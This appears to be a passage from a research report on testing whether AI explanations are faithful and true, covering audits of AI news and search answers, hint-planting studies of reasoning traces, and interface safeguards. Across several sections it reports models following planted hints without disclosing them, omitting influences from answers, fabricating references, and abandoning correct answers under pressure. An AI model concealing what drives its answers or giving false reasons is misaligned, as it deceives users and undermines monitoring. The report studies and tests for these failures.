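The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to assess news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, the study covered 2,709 answers from the free versions, in 14 languages and 18 countries.

Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details. An answer can have both kinds of problem if it is false and also cites a page that doesn't support it.

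The 31% also includes answers with missing sources, so it is not a count of wrong explanations. A missing source leaves the user without a reason rather than giving them a false one, as a misattributed claim does. A companion guide by EBU/BBC separates invented sources or links, inaccurate claims about where information came from, and credit given to the wrong outlet, but the headline figure combines these types of failure.

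EBU/BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of each of the other three assistants' answers, so the overall rate of 31% doesn't describe any of the four well. If every assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%, and Gemini produced more than half of the answers with these problems. A user's risk therefore depended heavily on which assistant they used.

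The figures may already be out of date. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, compares the study with one the BBC published in February 2025. The share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37% within the year. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since assistants compete with them for readers and can damage their reputation by misquoting them. Independent checks would therefore be useful, but the findings shouldn't be dismissed because of this stake.

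#### Google's AI Overviews

Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some of its search results. In an independent study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They appeared for 65% of searches worded as questions and under 10% of other searches.

The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages.

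| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vaguer support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gives 2023) |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) |
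| Nothing on the point | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS (no page mentions AXS) |

The last three rows add up to the paper's headline figure of 11.0% unsupported claims. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, so about 1.4 claims per overview were unsupported, though a few overviews may account for most of them.

An unsupported claim can still be true. The claim about Coachella tickets could be true, in which case only the citation is wrong. The claim about Artemis II is false if the cited pages are right. The audit checked claims only against sources, so it measures wrong explanations more directly than wrong answers.

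The 11% figure may be too high because the researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone made up almost 13% of the citations. If a claim's only source was a YouTube video, the check would have found nothing about it. Two people reviewed 100 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 98, but they used the same collected text, so they could not have caught this problem. The 4.1% of claims with contradictory or conflicting sources is a safer minimum.

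In another way, the check was generous, because a claim passed if any of the cited pages supported it. A typical overview cited eight pages, so a reader who opened only one or two could easily find nothing relevant.

Xu and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation of language models with web access, in which 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support from the cited sources. A stricter standard doesn't explain the whole difference, because just 15.4% of the claims in the overviews fail even if only clear support counts. The products and questions also differed, so neither figure represents AI assistants in general.

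Google's overviews cited fairly reputable websites, which averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. But a website's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the overview's claims.

The audit provides little evidence about high-stakes advice. Just over half of the searches were about sport, and only 74 of the 7,583 overviews were about health.

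#### Answers about health

HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports on an audit in which Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance in February 2025. Two experts judged about half of the responses to be problematic, but that finding is mainly about the answers. More relevant here, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references, partly because some of the references were fabricated.

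The median completeness score for references was 40%. References to real articles can also be incomplete, so this doesn't mean that 60% of the references were fake.

A fabricated reference is the easiest wrong explanation to expose, since anyone can search for the article. Google's overviews usually cited real pages, but sometimes the page didn't support the claim. The researchers got text from more than 99% of the pages they tried to collect. An unsupported claim is harder to notice than a fabricated reference because the link works, and users have to read the page to find the problem.

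### From a false reason to a harmful decision

Audits can establish that wrong explanations reach users, and roughly how often this happens for a particular product and set of questions, but not what people decided because of them. The auditors used their own ads, automated accounts and prepared questions, so in most cases nobody was making a decision. None of the audits described here documents a person who made a choice about health, money, shopping or credit because of a false explanation. This doesn't show that such cases are rare, because these audits could not have found them.

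Even reports on high-stakes advice tend to be about wrong answers. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a test by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, with more than 22,000 prompts about matters such as benefits, tax and health. One model answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. The article warns that following this advice would cause needless stress and expense, but doesn't identify anyone who did. The example is also a factual error in the advice itself.

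Suppose instead that the answer is right and only the reason is false. A bank's app correctly tells a customer that she doesn't qualify for a loan, but gives her income as the reason when the real reason is a missed payment. She spends a year trying to earn more, applies again, and is rejected again. Documenting such a case would require a copy of the explanation, proof that it was false, and evidence that the customer acted on it and would have done better without it.

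Each of these is hard to get. A chat assistant may word its reasons differently the next time, so unless the user kept a copy, the company may have the only record. The customer can't compare the stated reason with the bank's model, and may never suspect that the reason was false. She may also blame her wasted year on the refusal rather than the false reason, because the refusal is what she remembers.

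When the AI's answer is also wrong, it is even harder to tell whether the explanation contributed to a bad decision. Danry and colleagues could measure the effect of explanations on judgments of news headlines only because some participants saw the AI's verdict without a rationale. A report about one person's bad decision doesn't show what that person would have decided without the explanation.

Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. People who open fewer pages probably also check fewer claims. But the experiment didn't separate overviews with good citations from those with bad ones, so it doesn't show whether a false reason affected anyone's decision.

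Some researchers have studied TikTok using viewing histories that users obtained from the company under data protection law and donated. A similar study could collect the explanations people saw, check those that can be verified, and ask people what they did next. Researchers would also need to hide the explanations from some users at random to find out whether people acted because of them or would have followed the advice anyway.

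## Tests that find wrong explanations before release

Most tests of faithfulness rely on the fact that a company that builds an AI adviser can run it thousands of times, change one thing in the input and compare the outputs. For example, a bank can raise the income on a rejected loan application and resubmit it to see whether income was the real reason, which an outside auditor cannot do.

A developer testing a feature attribution mainly has to check whether it is faithful to the model. For a rationale, the developer also has to check whether its claims about the case are true and whether they support the advice.

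### What a LIME score means

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To build its simpler model g, LIME makes many altered copies of an input x, for example by removing random words from a review, and runs the original model f on each copy. The simpler model is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and the weights are the scores. LIME chooses the g that minimises

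L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

Here z is an altered copy of x, and πₓ(z) is a weight that increases with z's similarity to x. L is the total error g makes when imitating f, with errors near x counting most. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the list of features short enough to read.

The formula rewards g for matching f's outputs, but not for reaching them in the same way. The match can also be poor. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a review containing "not bad" is positive:

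| Words left in the review | Model's output |
|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 |
| "not" only | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting sum gives "not" a score of +0.3 and "bad" a score of 0. Yet deleting "bad" from the original review halves the output. The effect of each word depends on the other, which a simple sum can't represent. The imitation also gives the original review 0.6 instead of 0.8, so a developer could detect the problem by comparing g with f, which is the easiest test of a LIME explanation.

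Another easy test is to run LIME again on the same input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME samples the altered copies at random, which makes the scores uncertain. If the top features change from run to run, nobody should show them to a user.

Another weakness is that a weighted sum can fall outside the range of 0 to 1, where a probability must lie. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two fixes: fitting g to the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities, or transforming g's output to keep it between 0 and 1. Both make the feature scores harder to interpret.

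### Deleting the highlighted features

In a deletion test, the tester removes the highest-scoring features and records how much the output changes, then does the same with an equal number of random features. If the scores are faithful, removing the top features should change the output much more than removing random ones. Removing the lowest-scoring features should change it little, and testing this would catch the false zero for "bad".

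Deletion tests can fail when features duplicate each other. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with a missed payment or a recent bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. Deleting just one doesn't change the refusal, so each looks irrelevant. Testers can reduce this problem by deleting features in groups.

Deletion tests can also fail because a deletion produces an unnatural input. An X-ray with a black square over the break is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the square instead of the missing break. Filling the gap with the same area from a healthy patient's X-ray is usually better. Some testers instead retrain the model without the deleted features, but then they are testing a different model.

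### Randomising the model

Some heat maps trace the outline of whatever is in the picture, so they look sensible whatever the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to detect them. The tester replaces the numbers the model learned in training (its parameters) with random ones and draws the heat map again. A network with random parameters has learned nothing about the task, so a map that stays the same can't reflect what the original model learned.

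Adebayo and colleagues' simplest example is the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. One explanation of its output is its two weights, which show how sensitive the output is to each input. If the weights change, so does the explanation. For a large network, they randomise the parameters all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in one layer at a time. In a companion test, they retrain the model on shuffled labels.

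*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that did not depend on the model's parameters or training data, although both methods had done well on other measures. Guided backpropagation works backwards from the output to the pixels but alters the signal on the way. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave this signal unaltered did produce different maps when an image model was randomised.

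A method that fails the test isn't necessarily bad, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. Guided and plain backpropagation both passed on purpose-built images. The outcome also depends on how the randomisation is done. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. A map could change with every parameter and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

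### Tasks with a known answer

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used purpose-built pictures that each contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. The researchers trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. A faithful heat map should highlight the digit for the first model and the shape for the second, and the methods tested generally did this. Baer and colleagues used the same principle with graphs that had a single decisive peak or valley.

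A company can do this with its own data. It could stamp a small mark on every training picture of one class, like the copyright tag on the horse pictures, and retrain the model. It should then confirm that removing the mark changes the model's answers, because otherwise the model may have learned something else and the "known" answer would be wrong. Then it can check whether the heat map highlights the mark. But a stamp is easy to locate, so a method that finds one may still miss a subtle texture spread across the whole image.

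### When methods disagree

Two methods that highlight different features may be measuring different things and both be correct by their own definitions. Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant's income and repayment record both pass, and both do. Failing either one would reverse the decision, so a deletion test gives each feature full credit, while SHAP splits the credit and gives each half. If a pass on either were enough, failing just one would not reverse the decision, so the deletion test would give each feature no credit, while SHAP would still give each half.

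Disagreement between methods is therefore most useful for picking out cases to test more closely. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, since two methods can share a flaw. A team should also choose its method before looking at the results, because otherwise it will probably pick the map that looks most sensible.

Even professionals can misread an explanation that passes a faithfulness test. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about using two explanation tools to find common problems in data and models. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. One tool was SHAP. The other displayed a model that adds up one curve per feature, so its charts showed the model itself and could hardly have been unfaithful.

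A developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations hide the real basis of its decisions, so a buyer needs to be able to rerun the model.

### Planting a hint

Testers usually check a rationale or reasoning trace by adding something to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then seeing whether the text mentions it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful rationale should mention it.

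Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023. In one of their hints, the user suggests an answer and adds "but I'm curious to hear what you think" (reproduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, 2024). They found that hints like this changed models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations.

As an illustration, take 100 questions. The hint changes 40 answers to the suggested one, and 10 of the 40 rationales mention it. The disclosure rate is

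10 ÷ 40 = 25%.

The other 60 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them. With only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. Some answers also change by chance when a model answers the same question twice, so the tester should repeat the question without the hint to see how often that happens.

Looking only at the disclosure rate can also mislead a developer. In this example, the hint changed 30 of the 100 answers without the rationale mentioning it. Suppose an update makes the model more resistant, so that the hint changes only 10 answers and the rationale for one of them mentions it. The disclosure rate falls from 25% to 10%, but the number of answers changed without disclosure falls from 30 to nine, which is clearly better for users.

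#### What the tests have found

Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning traces in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, the trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me*. *Lie to Me* then used similar hints on 12 models released for anyone to run. Traces disclosed the hint for 69.7% of the 10,276 changed answers, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not reliably disclose more.

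Models disclosed 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints presented as the model's own earlier answer.

*Lie to Me* also compared reasoning traces, which users might not see, with final answers. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. The paper suggests that models suppress the information, but it may be missing because final answers are short and leave out most of what is in the trace. Whatever the cause, a company that shows customers only the answer needs to test the answer rather than the trace.

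Such figures are hard to compare across studies. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason at length. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models and found that 20.7% of responses mentioned the hint. That figure includes responses in which the hint did not affect the answer, so it is not a disclosure rate in the sense above.

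DeepSeek-R1 appears in all of these studies:

| Measurement | What counted as disclosure | Rate for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta | Keywords, in any response to a hinted question | 32.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | A language model's verdict, when the hint changed the answer | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | A description of the cue's influence, when it had one | 59% |
| *Lie to Me*, strict judge | The hint was a reason for the answer | 74.8% |
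| *Lie to Me*, lenient judge | Keywords, then a vote by three language models | 94.8% |

The studies used different hints and possibly different versions of the model, but the last two rows come from the same traces. Reports that quote a disclosure rate should say how the researchers counted it.

#### How far to trust an automated judge

Reading thousands of rationales takes too long, so researchers use keyword searches or another language model to judge them. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared three such methods on the 10,276 changed answers. Keywords alone gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%, keywords followed by a vote of three language models gave 82.6%, and a single, stricter language model gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the three-model vote and seventh under the stricter judge.

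The judges differed most on hints that cited a Stanford professor. Of the 2,034 traces with these hints, the lenient judge accepted 883 that the strict judge rejected, and the strict judge accepted two that the lenient judge rejected. A trace can mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason. The two judges' agreement score was 0.06, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Young had no human labels to compare them with, so the data can't show which judge was most accurate.

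Mehta's results show another problem with keywords. When instructed to look for hints and report them, every model did so in every trial of the main experiment, but 68.2% of responses were also counted as reporting a hint when there was none. The listed keywords include "hint" and "notice", so a response such as "I notice no hints" would apparently count as a report, and the true rate of false reports may be much lower. The instruction also reduced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models follow the misleading hints 23.7 points more often, and neither of these measurements depends on keywords.

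A team can correct for a judge's errors if it labels a sample by hand. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that their judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. Suppose a judge like that reads the 40 rationales from the earlier example and makes errors equally often in both directions. It would recognise eight of the 10 that mention the hint and wrongly credit six of the 30 that don't, which makes 14 of 40, or 35%. The correction is

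true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.35 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 25%.

#### Influences in a real product

An adviser that can read a customer's emails may pick up an opinion from them and tailor its advice to match. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models for this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They put signs of a person's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in material the model received through a tool. Some cues stated the preference, while others were raw emails or browsing histories from which the model had to infer it.

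All 15 models disclosed their decision to tailor the answer less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. They also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the cue than when it was stated. The gap in disclosure between cues in the user's message and cues from a tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably increase disclosure. Asking them to name their sources narrowed the gap for seven models, but in some cases by making them disclose less often when the cue was in the user's message.

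Some of these answers probably matched the person's preference by luck, since each question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model had taken a firm position without the cue. Even so, a company should plant hints everywhere its product gets information, including retrieved documents and saved profiles.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports more encouraging results for complicated influences. All eleven models tested sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, though some did so about ten times as often as others. When a hint took some working out, models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint only slightly more often than they gave that answer with no hint, with one clear exception. This makes sense if models need the trace to work out the hint. But many influences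 on everyday advice are simple, such as a brand name or the customer's stated opinion, and a trace may leave these out.

The same paper kept only questions that a model could answer correctly without a hint. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter roughly halved how often the model followed hints. The filter is sensible because following a hint may be reasonable when the model can't answer correctly without one.

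### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. No short text can list everything that affected a large network. They applied other tests to reasoning traces that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which is a deletion test for reasoning. In another, they made the model unlearn individual steps. For some models, more than half of these traces passed one of the other tests.

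They also sampled many traces for each question. When the hint came from a professor, one small model's chance of mentioning it in at least one trace rose to about 90% with 16 attempts. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or in labels attached to the question.

Their point is good if the question is whether reasoning traces contain useful evidence about a model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly advises researchers not to give up on traces, but to test whether they represent the decision process before using them as evidence. But a user sees one rationale, not sixteen. If it omits a hint that changed the answer, the user lacks the reason that would most affect whether to trust the advice. It seems right to count this as a failure in product testing, though the rest of the rationale may still be accurate.

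### Tests without a planted hint

As models improve, obvious hints mislead fewer of them, so the test has fewer changed answers to examine. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* instead looks for the contradictory answers described earlier, which need no hint. Each model answers ordinary questions and their reversals, such as whether one river is south of a salt flat and whether the salt flat is south of the river.

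The researchers wrote 4,834 such pairs and collected 10 responses to each question from each model. They flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a wider bias towards answering yes or no. The share of flagged pairs ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons at length. In one common pattern, a model gave different release dates for the same film depending on the wording of the question.

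A model with no hidden preference for yes or no could still contradict itself on this test, because wording may affect which facts it retrieves. A model with some other consistent bias would pass. But the test is easy to adapt to any adviser that compares two things, such as insurance policies or job applicants.

A more general approach is to test the stated reason by editing the input. If a bank's app blames a refusal on income, the tester raises the income and runs the application again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated a version of this for language models in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, a model was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a piece of code could produce. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently misled it.

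An investigation of this kind takes 5 to 15 edits and costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, to test whether they helped it predict the effect of an edit. With each tool, the agent predicted no better than it did from reading the conversation alone. For a small company, rerunning an edited input is probably a better use of time than examining the model's internal activity.

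The results need some interpretation because an edit may change more than one thing, and an answer can depend on two facts at once. If raising the income doesn't reverse the refusal, income may still have mattered alongside a missed payment, so the tester also has to edit both together.

### Evidence that self-explanations help

Rationales may still be useful despite the failures above. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They used forward simulation, with language models instead of people as the observers. For example, a model might assess a patient for heart disease and explain its answer. Other models would then predict its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation.

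They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 points. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%.

However, in 5% to 15% of cases all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car into four women to save four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would not swerve.

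Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation worked slightly better, which they take as evidence of self-knowledge. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the benefit therefore came from a sensible account of the case that any capable model could have written. Such an account is useful to a reader, but the gain is weak evidence that an explanation describes what happened inside a particular system.

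Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that both people and language models predicted a model's answers to altered questions better when they had its explanations. The gain depended on how the researchers altered the questions. It was about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and about 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted well without them.

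How convincing an explanation sounds is a poor guide to how well it helps people predict a model's behavior. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites earlier work in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but convincingness did not correlate with how well the explanations helped them predict the model.

### Does the rationale support the advice?

Coherence is easier to test than faithfulness because the tester needs only the text. The tester gives a reader the rationale without the advice and asks which answer it supports. If the reader picks a different answer from the system's, or can't pick one, the explanation is incoherent. Hiding the advice matters because a reader who has seen it may fill gaps in the argument without noticing. This test would probably have caught many of the deliberately mismatched explanations in the building experiment.

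Language models can do much of this reading when the possible answers are clear. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, one model labelled whether each piece of reasoning supported yes or no. A stronger model repeated the task for three of the tested systems and gave the same label 99.3% of the time. The two models agreed far more often than judges of disclosure do, though two judges can still make the same mistake.

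Reasoning traces also need the check. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes between reasoning constructed to justify an answer the model has already chosen and reasoning whose steps don't really connect to the question or the answer. A coherence check can catch the broken connections, but it will miss a neat justification of an answer chosen in advance.

A system may also reason its way to the right answer and then give a wrong one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases where a model abandons a right answer over several rounds of pressure, and checks whether the reasoning trace at the first wrong answer still reaches the right one. A developer of a chat adviser could run the same check by having a tester repeatedly insist that correct advice is wrong.

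A coherent explanation can make wrong advice persuasive as well as right advice, so teams should report coherence separately for each. They should not train a system to maximise coherence without also improving the system's accuracy.

### Are the claims true?

To check the facts, a tester splits the rationale into separate claims and compares each one with a source. For general knowledge, the source might be a reference work or documents the company has vetted. For a claim about a particular case, the source is material from that case, such as the X-ray or the customer's account. The tester should record whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't cover it.

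If the system cites sources, the tester can compare its claims with the cited pages, as Xu and colleagues did for Google's summaries. A company responsible for the advice also needs to check the claims that could do the most damage against an independent source, in case the cited page is wrong.

An automated checker can compare thousands of claims, but its errors matter most when false claims are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 90% of the false ones but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It will flag 45 false claims and about 48 true ones, so just over half of its warnings will be mistakes, and 9.3% of claims will appear false instead of 5%. The team can correct this figure with the method used above for disclosure if it has checked enough claims by hand to estimate how often the checker makes each kind of error. That sample must include claims the checker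 passed, or the team won't find the false ones it missed.

Asking a language model whether a claim is true is a much weaker test when the model has no source to check against, because a model trained similarly to the one that made the claim may make the same error.

### A test plan for a small design team

A team of three or four people can run most of these tests in a few weeks. The sample sizes below are suggestions, and a medical or financial product would need larger samples. The tests that take the least work and the ones that affect later steps come first.

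1. **Write down what the explanation claims.** Decide whether users will take it as an account of how the system decided, as an argument about the case, or both. Ask a few colleagues who didn't build it to describe what it shows. If they misread it, fix that before testing anything else.

2. **Collect about 200 realistic cases.** Include at least 50 in which the advice is wrong, because explanations may fail differently there. Save the exact text or picture that a user would see. Agree now on how many failures would stop the release, so that the results don't influence the standard.

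3. **Label 100 explanations by hand.** Two people should work separately, then discuss their disagreements. Use the labels to measure the errors of any automated judge, and discard a judge that can't reliably tell good explanations from bad ones.

4. **Check coherence with the advice hidden.** Report the results separately for right and wrong advice.

5. **Check the facts.** Start with claims that could change what a user does, such as a dose, a deadline or a legal requirement. Have someone who knows the subject review everything the checker flags and a random sample of what it passes.

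6. **Test faithfulness by rerunning the system.** For a feature attribution, repeat the explanation several times, compare deletion of the top features with random deletion, randomise the parameters if the team has access to them, and try a planted clue. For a rationale or trace, edit the stated reason and see whether the advice changes, then plant hints in every channel the product uses. Run each version about 10 times to separate real effects from chance.

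7. **Decide what to do with explanations that fail.** If the facts are right but the text is unfaithful, the team can present it as an argument about the case and stop describing it as the system's reasoning. If the facts are wrong or the text doesn't fit the advice, the team should fix it or leave it out, since a warning to users is a separate measure that needs its own trial.

8. **Test the remaining explanations on intended users.** Compare them with advice alone, and include wrong advice. A better score in the earlier steps may not help anyone, as small gains in correctness don't always improve what people do.

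9. **Repeat the tests after every change of model, instructions or data source.** Keep some cases that nobody has used to tune the system. If 100 fresh explanations contain no errors at all, the true error rate could still be about 3%, so the team should go on sampling explanations after release.

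## Trials of interface safeguards

Checks before release will let some wrong explanations through, so researchers have also tried changing what users see or do when they get advice. They have had people answer before seeing the advice, shown the AI's confidence level, added sources and taught people where the AI tends to fail. One team proposes keeping the advice from the decision-maker altogether.

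Most of these trials measure how people respond to wrong advice. Few control whether the explanation is also wrong, so they are better evidence about wrong advice than about misleading explanations.

A safeguard can reduce over-reliance in two ways. People may get better at telling right advice from wrong, or they may become more suspicious of all advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two with a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise:

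d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0.

Take the earlier worked example, in which people accepted 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, and suppose a warning message lowers these figures to 75% and 47%. Then d′ is

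1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 before the warning, and

0.67 − (−0.08) = 0.75 after it.

Over-reliance fell by 23 percentage points, but people are no better at telling good advice from bad. With the AI from that example, their accuracy drops from 78% to about 71%. Reporting only the fall in over-reliance would make this warning look like a success.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants were asked to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, saw it only on request, or had to wait for it. With these designs, people accepted wrong suggestions less often than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and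 people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

The main result is about wrong suggestions, and a person who ignored the AI completely would do well on that measure. Designers also need to know how much correct advice people rejected.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The same paper cites a trial that showed some people only part of the AI's solution and left them to work out the rest. These people accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw no explanation, but those who saw the complete solution did better still, perhaps because a complete solution is easier to check. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people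 give to language models, cites work in which forcing may have made people more inclined to defer to the AI.

Answering first can also lead people to defend a mistake. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final ones 81.7%. Teams switched from a right answer to an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and missed a right AI answer in 3.9%.

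Those rates are low, but every team answered first, so the tournament can't show whether answering first was the reason. The players were also experts who could discuss each answer. They did much worse when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one, failing to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. The players probably took the agreement as independent confirmation.

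### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence score should help people judge when to be careful if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, but in the tournament it often didn't. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ. When the players and an AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence worked about as well as chance. Teams rarely gave the score as their reason for a decision, and when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

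Part of the problem was that different developers had built the 16 AI systems, so a confidence score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. A company with a single model can more easily check its scores by comparing them with how often the model is right. But it should do this separately for cases where users tend to disagree with the AI, since that is where the score could change a decision.

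*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares a probability display with explanations written by a language model. People solving visual pattern puzzles got 24.6% right on their own and between 53.5% and 60.5% with different kinds of AI support. Those who saw an explanation agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 75.8% for those who saw the predicted probability. When the AI was wrong, the explanation group found the right answer only 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the probability group.

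With the probability display, accuracy was 8.4 points lower when the AI was right and 21.3 points higher when it was wrong, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = .210 and p = .055). The experiment also found no overall gain in accuracy from probabilities, heat maps or explanations over the prediction alone. If the two differences are real, the probability display would produce more right answers overall when the AI is right less than about 72% of the time, and fewer when it is right more often. The display is worth testing again with more people.

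Bo, Wan and Anderson compared uncertainty displays with other safeguards in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* The 400 participants either answered logic questions from the law school admission test or estimated numbers from pictures. Everyone gave an answer before seeing a language model's advice. Depending on the group, the advice came with a disclaimer, with the uncertain parts highlighted, or with the final answer removed so that people had to infer it from the reasoning.

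The safeguards reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people's reliance more appropriate. People mostly became more suspicious, as in the invented example above. In some conditions they also felt more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice. This is a strong reason to doubt disclaimers in particular, since a warning that the AI can make mistakes doesn't help people identify which answers are wrong.

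### Showing sources and contradictions

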